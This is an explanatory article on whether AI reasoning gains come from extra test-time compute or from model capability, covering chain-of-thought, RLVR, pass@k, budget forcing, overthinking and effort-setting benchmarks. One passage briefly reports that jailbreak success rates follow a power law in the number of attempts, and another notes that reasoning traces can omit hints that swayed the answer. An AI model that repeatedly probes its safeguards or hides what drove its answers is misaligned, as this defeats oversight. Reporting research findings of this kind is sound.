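# Reasoning in AI models: compute budget or cognitive capability?

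## What are the two ways of understanding reasoning in AI models?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text before it gives its answer. On problems in mathematics, programming and science, these models usually score higher than earlier language models, and they usually score even higher when they write more.

Reasoning in AI models can be understood as either a compute budget or a cognitive capability. On the budget view, the extra text a model generates is additional computation at the moment of use, which raises accuracy much as extra time does in an exam. The open question on this view is how much computation to use and for which problems. On the capability view, the higher scores come mainly from an ability that some models have and others lack, however much computation they use.

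Which view is right affects how to test models and forecast their performance. If the compute-budget view is right, a weak model given a lot of compute can replace a strong one, and a test score means little unless we know how much compute the model used. If the capability view is right, a given model can't solve some problems however much compute it uses, and only different training will change that.

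### From tokens to reasoning traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Each new token takes roughly one or two arithmetic operations per parameter (a number set during training), plus an amount that grows with the length of the text. The difficulty of the question doesn't affect this total, so a model does about as much computation for the token that completes "the capital of France is" as for the first token of the answer to an olympiad problem.

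A model that has to answer immediately can do very little computation to find the answer. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, it gets 10,000 more passes through the network, and each pass can use what earlier passes wrote. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, as performing "iterative computation" in this way.

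Chain-of-thought reasoning started as a way of phrasing the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight worked solutions before each question and left the models unchanged. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the examples showed only final answers, the model answered 27. When they included written steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they gave only an answer.

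OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, moved step-by-step reasoning from the prompt into training. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of abstract reasoning, described o1 as applying the "let's think step by step" idea at both training time and test time. OpenAI did not publish most details of the training. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, and published its training method, which Raschka (2026) summarises in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a symbolic mathematics package or a set of software tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and training adjusts the parameters to make responses like the successful ones more probable. DeepSeek rewarded only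 the final answer and its format, not the reasoning trace, but the model still learned to write explanations, abandon dead ends and correct itself.

Today users can turn the amount of thinking up or down. The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released in July 2026, have five or six effort settings each, according to Raschka. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual settings as none, low, medium, high, extra high and max, and stresses that the underlying model is the same at every setting. This is useful to researchers because it makes deliberation "an independent variable rather than a model property", in the words of *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive bias at different reasoning budgets. The study still counted the tokens that models consumed instead of relying on the requested budget, because the setting controls the amount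 of thinking less tightly than it appears to.

### Three ways to spend computation on an answer

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Longer reasoning traces are one of several ways to use it. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) picture the possible responses to a prompt as a tree, where each fork is a choice of token and each leaf is a finished response. A developer can use compute to extend one path, generate many leaves, or choose between branches at the forks.

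One way to spend more compute on reasoning is to lengthen a single trace. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a blunt method for this called budget forcing. When the trace passes a limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking phase, and the model has to answer. When the model begins to end the phase too early, the software suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues. This is simple to run, but it relies on a single line of reasoning, so the model has to detect an early mistake and correct it later in the same trace.

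The second way is to let the model attempt the problem many times independently and then select one answer. The answer can be chosen by a vote or by a verifier, which is a program, model or person that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. The figures in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) show how much accuracy depends on the selection. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when 64 attempts voted, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. However, as the number of candidates grows, so does the chance that a learned scorer gives a wrong one a high score. Hariri and colleagues cite published cases in which accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew.

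Search uses compute to decide which partial solutions to continue. A verifier or a learned score rates them, and the system extends the promising ones and drops the rest. This can use far less compute than finishing every attempt. But once the system has dropped every partial solution that leads to the right answer, continuing the search won't find it, however much compute is used.

Hariri and colleagues warn against treating these procedures as interchangeable amounts of one "budget". The warning seems right, because a vote among sixty-four answers may use as much compute as a single trace sixty-four times as long, yet the two may fail on quite different problems.

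### What repeated attempts can and cannot reach

The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k of them fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

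1 − (1−p)^k.

If a model has a probability p = 2% of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 87% of the time. If p = 0, it will never solve the problem, however many attempts it makes.

In practice p is rarely exactly zero, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability unless the sampling rule cuts off the unlikely tokens. But if p is one in a billion, it would take about a billion attempts to have a 63% chance of at least one success. On any budget that someone would pay for, the chance of success is effectively zero. The difference between "expensive" and "impossible" is therefore one of degree, which is one reason the two readings are hard to tell apart.

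Averages over many problems can hide the difference. One model might have a 30% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while another always solves the same 30% of the problems and never the others. Both have a pass@1 of 30%. With ten attempts per problem, the first solves about 97% of the problems, while the second still solves 30%.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues made pass@k standard in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. They drew n attempts per problem (n = 200), counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The average over problems estimates pass@k without the bias that comes from putting a measured p into the simpler formula. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.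 *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimate holds only if the attempts are independent draws from the model.

Pass@k also assumes that something can recognise the right attempt. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with further training, which solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the real software tests were used to choose among them, but 44.5% when the choice was based on the model's own average token probability. Most of the gain therefore depended on the tests. Pass@k is also less informative when questions have few possible answers, because blind guessing among four options gets 94% of questions right at least once in ten attempts.

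### Movement along a curve and differences between curves

Write A(M, T, B) for the accuracy of model M on a set of tasks T when it may spend budget B. Hold M and T fixed and vary B, and the result is the model's performance curve. Hariri and colleagues define the same object as G(B), the expected score at budget B, averaged over tasks and over the randomness in sampling. Nothing in the definition requires the curve to rise. (Its measured shape is the subject of the next section.)

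The budget reading explains gains by movement along one model's curve as the budget changes from B₁ to B₂, A(M, T, B₂) − A(M, T, B₁). The capability reading explains them by the gap between two models' curves at the same budget, A(M₂, T, B) − A(M₁, T, B).

Most real comparisons change both the model and the budget, so the share of the gain credited to each depends on which change is counted first. Suppose an older model scores 20% on a small budget and 30% on a large one, while a newer model scores 40% and 80%. Making both changes raises the score by 60 points. Counting the budget increase first credits 10 points to the budget and 50 to the model, while counting the model change first credits 40 to the budget and 20 to the model. Neither order is the correct one. The 30 points credited differently come from the newer model's greater skill at turning computation into right answers, so there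 is some case for crediting them to either the model or the budget.

Real models can also use different numbers of tokens under the same cap. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small base model, pretrained on text but not trained for reasoning, with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, with the same cap of 8,192 tokens, the base model solved 10.0% at the first attempt and the trained one 19.3%. Training also made the model's responses longer, averaging 6,504 tokens against the base model's 3,248, so the scores don't measure the gap between the two models' curves at equal budget.

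A compute budget also needs a unit, and an effort setting is a poor one. Sun and colleagues studied agent tasks, in which a model makes many calls and uses tools, and kept only the tasks that a model solved at every effort setting. On these tasks, GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.58 times as much at "none" as at "low", because it made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning switched off, compared with 5.4 at "low".

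M can also include more than the trained parameters. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) compared several strategies for using the same models and found that the simple ones stopped improving at a level that more elaborate ones exceeded. Although the experiments covered few models and datasets, they show that changing the procedure around a model can produce a better curve. Hariri and colleagues conclude that reasoning is a property of the whole inference system.

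### The case for each reading

The budget reading starts from how models compute. Computation per token is fixed, so a problem that needs more steps than one pass can hold needs more tokens, whatever the model. The first advantage Wei and colleagues gave for their method was that it lets "additional computation" go to problems with more steps. OpenAI's launch charts for o1 show accuracy on AIME rising steadily with the logarithm of test-time compute. *o1* (2024), a reference page on the model, quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying on the day of the launch, "we aim for future versions to think for hours, days, even weeks". He added that inference would cost more and asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug.

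Those who see reasoning as a compute budget can also answer the objection that training matters. *Continually self-improving AI* reports that 1,000 training examples were enough to build a competitive reasoning model, and infers that reasoning capability is "latent in pretrained weights". If so, training for reasoning mostly teaches a model to use more compute. But this supports the compute-budget reading less than it seems to, because a latent ability is still an ability, and a model without it would gain nothing from the same 1,000 examples.

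The same launch document also offers some support for the capability reading. OpenAI wrote that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes." An older model without that skill just produces more text when it writes for longer, as Wei and colleagues' small models did. OpenAI's table also suggests that changing the model helped more than adding attempts. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, scored 9.3% on AIME with one attempt and 13.4% when its answers were chosen by a vote across 64 attempts, while o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt.

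This is good evidence that voting could not close the gap, but weaker evidence about compute budgets in general. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum compute setting and published no token counts with these scores, so one attempt by o1 may have used as much compute as many attempts by GPT-4o. Voting also picks the most common answer, so if a model finds the right answer in 2% of its attempts and a particular wrong answer in 20%, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. A verifier might have picked out the right answer on many of those problems.

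### What "cognitive capability" can mean

People who call reasoning a capability may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

The weakest claim is that the model solves more problems at equal compute budgets. This claim is about results and doesn't cover how the model gets them.

A stronger claim is that the answer depends on the content of the intermediate steps in the trace. In an early test by Wei and colleagues, the model wrote a row of dots in place of its steps and was about as accurate as with ordinary prompting. Against this claim, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites experiments in which hints swayed reasoning models' answers, but the models mentioned those hints less than half the time. Those experiments show that a trace can omit a cause of the answer, but not that the steps it contains have no effect on the answer.

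The most demanding claim is that the model directs its own thinking by judging which problems deserve effort, when to change approach and when to give up. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave models a whole exam with one shared token budget and found that they mostly worked through the questions in order and paid little attention to how many points each was worth. The paper calls allocating effort across questions in this way "a distinct capability", and a model can evidently lack it even if its accuracy on single questions improves well with a larger token budget.

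### What each reading predicts

The most familiar result in the field is that accuracy rises with longer reasoning traces. This result fits both the compute-budget and the capability readings, since a capability also needs a long enough trace to work. The questions below distinguish the two readings better.

| Question | Budget reading | Capability reading |
|---|---|---|
| Can a weaker model match a stronger one by spending more? | Yes, at some rate of exchange | Only where it already succeeds now and then; elsewhere its curve levels off lower |
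| Do many attempts by a base model reach what its RLVR-trained version solves? | Yes; training made success cheaper | No; some problems stay unsolved at any practical k |
| Does the content of the intermediate tokens matter? | Little, if tokens only buy extra passes | A great deal |
| What happens as problems get harder? | The price rises, and more spending restores accuracy | Past some difficulty, more spending stops helping |
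| Does a reasoning model keep its lead on unfamiliar problems at equal budgets? | Most of the lead disappears | The lead remains |
| Who should divide up the budget? | A fixed outside rule does about as well as the model | A model that judges difficulty well gets more from the same total |

The evidence in the row on content counts more against a crude version of the budget view than against a careful one. A pass can use an earlier result only if a token recorded it, so even someone who thinks of reasoning purely as computation can expect a string of dots to fail. An experiment would count against the careful version only if it kept the recorded results intact and changed something else about the steps, such as their order or logic.

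## What happens to accuracy when a model thinks for longer?

When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts, one plotting AIME accuracy against test-time compute and the other against training compute. Accuracy rose steadily in both. This suggested that developers could scale thinking time much as they had scaled training, and several groups soon tried to reproduce the test-time trend with simpler methods.

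### What a log-linear curve means

Both of OpenAI's charts had a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means that accuracy is log-linear in compute:

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(B),

where B is the budget and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds.

If a model scored 40% with 1,000 tokens per problem and gained 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in tokens, it would score 50% with 10,000 tokens, 60% with 100,000 and 70% with a million. The first 10-point gain would require 9,000 extra tokens per problem, the second 90,000 and the third 900,000. At $10 per million tokens, an answer would cost one cent at 40% accuracy and $10 at 70%.

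When thinking time is plotted on a logarithmic axis, accuracy appears to rise steadily, but on an ordinary axis the same points climb steeply and then almost flatten out. Accuracy can therefore keep rising while returns diminish sharply. Even on the logarithmic axis, the line has to bend eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

### Why repeated attempts give a similar curve

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found a similar curve when models attempted the same problem repeatedly. Coverage, their name for pass@k, rose with the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude, often log-linearly. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result of any system at the time was 43%.

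If every fault had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 25 attempts would fix almost 99% of them. The actual rise is slower. For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, however, coverage follows a power law, −log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b), which approaches full coverage much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines where this power law comes from.

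Differences in difficulty between problems are enough to make coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, rise in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart, even if the model's last attempt is no better than its first. In a hypothetical test, a quarter of the problems have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%. Coverage is 19% after 10 attempts, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 22 and 25 points because it brings roughly one more group of problems within reach.

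The same power law also describes jailbreaking, which has little to do with reasoning. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce output that its safety training should prevent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* cites work in which the negative logarithm of the average jailbreaking success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts.

Brown and colleagues stress that gains in coverage carry over directly to accuracy in programming and formal proofs, where software can pick out the right attempt. OpenAI's results at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics show how much selection matters. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points when it could submit 50 programs per problem, and would have averaged 156 if OpenAI had picked the 50 at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. OpenAI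 used no selection method in that case, since the competition's own tests did the selecting.

Without a checker, the gain can be close to zero. A vote among 64 attempts had helped o1 on AIME, but it raised the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, only from 77.3% to 78.0%. On the biology questions, the vote scored slightly lower than a single attempt.

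### Cutting a model short and making it go on

Repeated sampling does not change the length of each trace. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce o1's curve with a single trace. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, selected for difficulty, diversity and quality. They controlled the length of the model's thinking by budget forcing, which means cutting the thinking off or adding "Wait" to extend it.

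The resulting model, s1-32B, beat o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. It scored 50% on the 2024 AIME without added "Waits" and 57% with them. That exam has 30 problems, so the model solved about two more with the extra thinking.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the two halves of budget forcing separately and concluded that most of the apparent scaling came from cutting models short. Wu lowered the maximum length step by step for s1 and three other models, and accuracy fell each time. One of the three, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is the model s1 was built from. It had no training on long traces and scored poorly even at full length. Plotted against compute, such results form a rising curve, but the top of the curve is the model's ordinary performance and the lower points are its accuracy when it is stopped before it has finished.

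Models that normally write short solutions began to answer fewer problems correctly once the token limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed. But s1 could still answer some problems correctly with a third of its usual text, probably because long traces often contain the answer early on, followed by a check or another solution.

Adding "Wait" raised accuracy much less. Over repeated runs on AIME, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rose from 15.6% to 18.9% after two "Waits", while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs stayed at 77.8%. Across four models, between 70% and 99% of answers were the same as before the latest "Wait". The answers that changed could go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model first chose 9.11, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to 9.11 after another. In such a case, more thinking helps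 only if something outside the model stops it at the right time.

Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write longer traces through reinforcement learning and became more accurate as it did so. The contrast is fair, but the R1-Zero chart follows the model through training. Each point belongs to a different version of the model, so the chart shows movement between the performance curves described in the previous section, not along one of them.

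A later experiment suggests that training can also reduce how much accuracy a model gains from thinking longer. *Budget Internalization* (2026) examined a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, after RLVR with a fixed budget of about 4,000 tokens. The training raised accuracy within that budget, but the model lost the gains it would otherwise have made from a larger one. The experimenters then removed the model's final answer, added "Wait" and let it continue the same trace. The model used more tokens, but this did not restore the lost gains.

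For its budget curves, *Budget Internalization* counts a response only if it is correct and finishes within the budget. A curve drawn from one set of saved responses under this rule can't fall, because a larger budget can only add correct responses to those already counted. To find out whether longer thinking lowers accuracy, an experimenter has to make the model keep thinking, or compare long and short traces on the same question.

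### When accuracy rises and then falls

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly added "Wait" to the traces of three models to make them continue well past the point where they would have stopped. The models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and on two harder sets of mathematics problems, a pattern they call overthinking.

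Ghosal and colleagues explain the pattern by the spread of a model's answers. In their account, longer thinking makes the answers more varied without making them better, and more variety can raise the average score for a while. They illustrate this with a simple model in which answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the centre of that curve lies a distance d from the right answer. The reward is also a bell curve, centred on the right answer with width w, so near misses earn something. The average reward is then

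1/√(2π(w² + s²)) · exp(−d² / (2(w² + s²))).

The exponential factor reduces the average reward when the answers are centered away from the right one. This reduction becomes less severe as s grows, because a wider spread puts more answers near the right one. The factor in front shrinks as s grows, because the same number of answers is spread over a wider range. If d is larger than w, the average reward rises with s until w² + s² equals d², and then falls. If d is smaller than w, any increase in s lowers the average reward.

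Suppose that w = 1. The table compares a model that aims 3 units away from the right answer with one that aims exactly at it. (The rewards are heights of a curve, not percentages, so only their relative sizes matter.)

| Spread of answers (s) | Average reward, aim off by 3 | Average reward, aim correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.178 |
| 2.83 | 0.081 | 0.133 |
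| 5 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

The badly aimed model does eight times better at a spread of 2.83 than at 0.5, although its aim hasn't improved, so Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains from extended thinking an illusion.

To test the idea on a real model, they sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same and grows as they become more varied. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. If they used natural logarithms, the higher figure corresponds to about 16 equally likely answers. On MATH-500, a harder set, accuracy rose by 1.5 points when entropy increased slightly, but fell when entropy increased a lot.

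This is reasonable evidence that answers scatter when someone forces a model to continue for too long, and scatter could well explain the fall in accuracy. It is weaker evidence that scatter explains the rise, because a wrong maths answer earns nothing for being close, and random scatter among many possible numbers would rarely hit the right one.

Another result in the same paper counts against scatter as the cause of the rise. When Ghosal and colleagues used about 16,000 tokens on many separate short traces and took a vote, the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 10 points, to roughly 92%. So the model's most common answer was already right on about 92% of the problems, and more scatter could only have lowered its accuracy on those. To produce the whole five-point rise, scatter alone would have had to raise accuracy on the other 8% by more than 60 points, which isn't plausible.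 At least some of the early gain probably came from the model catching slips on problems it could already solve.

The paper also recommends using the vote in practice. With the same 16,000 tokens in a single trace, accuracy fell by about 12 points. However, the experimenters used small distilled models and forced them to keep thinking, and the paper leaves larger models to future work. The result doesn't show that a model that stops on its own will overthink in the same way.

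### Longer traces on misleading problems

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. Models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks as their reasoning traces grew, so the researchers built five main tasks. They counted a trend as inverse only if accuracy changed by more than two percentage points (or the error in numerical predictions changed by a comparable amount) and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

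*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) lists counting with distractors and regression with spurious correlations among the tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Both contain material that looks useful but isn't, and a longer trace gives the model more opportunity to use it. Accuracy hardly fell with longer reasoning on tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones, so increasing model size and lengthening the trace seem to cause errors in different ways.

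*Lost in the Noise* (2026) varied the misleading material directly. The experimenters generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. Without distractors, longer traces were more accurate on Musique, where the model has to combine several facts, and on a simulated retail-service task, but less accurate on two other benchmarks. With distractors chosen to be hard to dismiss, longer traces were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model.

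The comparison is between answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. But a model that has taken a wrong turn may write more because of it, in which case cutting its trace short wouldn't make the answer right.

The same caution applies to the largest comparison of strategies so far, in which Agarwal and colleagues generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models on three AIME papers and GPQA Diamond. They split each model's traces into short and long, and compared them only on problems that had both. For DeepSeek-R1, short traces were more accurate on both easy problems (95% against 72%) and hard ones (61% against 48%). For Qwen3-32B, short traces were more accurate on easy problems (75% against 63%), but long traces were more accurate on hard ones (45% against 22%).

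The paper divides reasoning models into "short-horizon" and "long-horizon" types on this basis, and suggests that the difference comes from the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in training. The long-horizon group is less consistent than its label implies, because only one of its three models, Qwen3-32B, gained much from long traces on hard problems. GPT-OSS-120B gained 5 points and a distilled version of R1 gained 1.

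There is firmer evidence that accuracy depends heavily on how a model uses its tokens. The study included beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the ones that the model rates most probable. Widening the beam either didn't change accuracy or lowered it. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 33.3% with beam search and 83.3% with a vote among eight separate attempts, though the two methods used almost the same number of tokens on average. A probable sentence isn't necessarily part of a correct solution, and a beam tends to fill up with near-copies of one line of thought. With plenty of compute, a vote among many attempts worked best for every type of model.

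### Two tests of current models

Most of these experiments used small or older models and forced the length of their traces. Users of current models instead choose an effort setting, and the model stops on its own. Two benchmarks from late 2026 report results by effort setting, and they show opposite trends.

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food-delivery company in New York and gives models its database, which has 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The 210 tasks include forecasting costs, finding fraudulent accounts and deciding where to cut bonuses. The model queries the database, analyses the data in Python and submits a decision, which a grader scores by its consequences in the simulation. The table gives mean scores, mostly out of 100, for seven of the fourteen models.

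| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

The GPT-6 and Claude models gained accuracy at each higher setting, while the scores of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 hardly changed above medium. Each model ran each task once per setting, and the 95% confidence intervals extend up to about 8 points either side, so the small dips are weak evidence that accuracy fell. The table also can't show whether the gains are log-linear, because "medium" and "high" aren't fixed multiples of compute.

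More effort can let a model solve a task it otherwise fails. In one task, models had to build a dashboard comparing the effect of discounts on members and non-members of a loyalty programme, and only three of 47 runs produced the right table. The successful runs, one each by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, all used the extra-high setting, and these models failed at every lower one. GPT-6.1 Sol first counted anyone with an open contract as a member. It checked this rule against a day's orders and found 1,057 from supposed members who had received no member benefit. Its second rule counted too few members because it ignored a seven-day grace period after a failed payment. Its third rule left only seven mismatches.

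More effort helped less when a model had misunderstood the task's purpose. In one family of tasks, the model has to cut courier bonuses without driving up the extra pay that the company offers when couriers are scarce. The average score across all models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7 when the prompt stated the purpose of the bonuses and mentioned that the company had randomly withheld some of them. No model in the table gained as much from more effort, although those gains were measured on the whole benchmark rather than on this one family of tasks.

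*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested models in League of Legends, a video game that keeps running while the model thinks. The model sees screenshots and controls a character by mouse and keyboard. It has 5 to 20 minutes for each of 36 tasks, such as reaching a certain level or destroying a tower. Two experienced players showed that all 36 are possible. Three models completed fewer tasks at high effort than at low: GPT-6 Astra completed 9 at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high; GPT-6.1 Sol completed 5, 4 and 4; and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 2, 1 and 0.

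A drop of three tasks in single runs could easily be chance. But none of the three models completed more tasks at high effort than at low, which is more telling because all three were also tested on Argo-Bench. On that benchmark, raising effort from low to high improved GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 19 points and Astra's by 14.

The tests differ mainly in what happens while the model thinks. Argo-Bench's database doesn't change, so a model can try a rule, find it wrong and try another, using up nothing but compute. In League of Legends, the game continues while the model thinks, so more thinking leaves less time to act. At low effort, Astra took an average of 7.47 seconds to respond and made 43.9 responses per game. At high effort, it took 16.67 seconds and made 27.1. Each decision may have been better considered, but Astra made fewer of them and based each on older information about the game.

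In one game, Astra (at medium effort) received a screenshot of its character fighting monsters and took 144 seconds to respond. During that time the character killed a monster and died. Astra's response included a click on a point in the fight, but by the next screenshot an inactivity warning covered that part of the screen.

Yu attributes only part of the result to delay. GPT-6.1 Sol responded faster at high effort than at medium but did no better, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash responded in under three seconds at low effort but wasted many of its turns clicking in the wrong places.

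### Inferring ability from a curve

The exact shape of a rising curve does little to distinguish the budget reading from the capability reading. Accuracy can grow with the logarithm of compute because a test mixes easy and hard problems, as in the invented test with four groups, or because the model is stopped early. In Wu's results, a weak model and a strong one both produced rising curves when their answers were cut short, so a rising curve alone doesn't show whether a model reasons well.

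The best accuracy available at a given compute budget can't fall as the budget grows, because some of the budget can go unused. Agarwal and colleagues found that this accuracy rose for each type of model when they picked the best strategy at every budget level. Accuracy that falls with longer thinking is therefore compatible with the budget reading, and shows that one way of using compute has stopped working. It also shows that the model didn't stop in time or keep the right answer once it had it, which those who see reasoning as a capability can fairly count as a missing skill.

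A plateau in accuracy may come from the method of using extra tokens rather than from a limit on the model's ability, even though it looks more like such a limit than any other curve shape does. Ghosal and colleagues' smallest model got worse with one long trace and better with many short ones, on the same problems and with the same number of tokens. Inferring a limit would require seeing the plateau under several quite different strategies, preferably with a reliable checker to pick out any correct answer.

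On Argo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both scored 19.5 at low effort, but at extra-high effort Sonnet scored 51.8 and Sol 36.8. Sonnet's score therefore rose by nearly twice as much as Sol's for the same change of setting. On the budget reading, the larger gain could simply reflect higher spending, because at extra-high effort Sonnet made twice as many calls per task as Sol and cost more than four times as much.

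At extra-high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 12.8 points higher than GPT-6 Sol. It made 24 calls per task instead of 38 and cost $0.49 instead of $0.85. Unless its tokens were cheaper and its traces much longer, the newer model used less compute, and the gain came from a change in the model rather than from more thinking.

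## Can longer thinking make up for a weaker model?

If reasoning depends only on compute, a weak model that thinks for long enough should match a strong one. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a smaller model with extra time to reason can often outperform "a much larger model that is forced to give an immediate answer". In practice, though, the larger model can think for longer too. A fair test therefore gives both models the same amount of compute, which requires a way to measure it.

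### Counting compute

A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2 × 7 billion × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to generate 10,000 tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters uses the same amount to generate 1,000 tokens. By this estimate, making a model ten times larger increases the computation per answer as much as making its reasoning trace ten times longer.

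This measure leaves out the part of the compute per token that grows with the length of the text. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, that part adds almost a fifth to the compute for a 10,000-token trace. For a typical 70-billion-parameter model writing 1,000 tokens, it adds about 1%. The measure also leaves out waiting time. A model writes the tokens of a single trace one after another, whereas separate attempts can run in parallel.

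The largest omission from a comparison of answers alone is the cost of training, which was higher for the 70-billion-parameter model. Whether that extra cost matters depends on how many answers the developer can spread it over.

### Exchange rates between training and thinking

The clearest measurement of how longer thinking trades off against a stronger model comes from Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex by having them play against themselves. Before each move, the networks searched a tree of possible continuations. Jones varied both the training compute and the size of the tree, which ranged from 1 to 512 positions.

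On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. At that rate, an agent that searches 450 positions per move would play as well as one with ten times the training compute that searches 30, or one with a hundred times the training compute that searches 2.

Longer search can make up for less training only within limits. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so a poorly trained network gained from searching more and then levelled off. Jones also noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of their games. The win rate would be the same if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number won. On that picture, even skill acquired in training amounts to having more draws, which would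 support the compute-budget view. Jones treated the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

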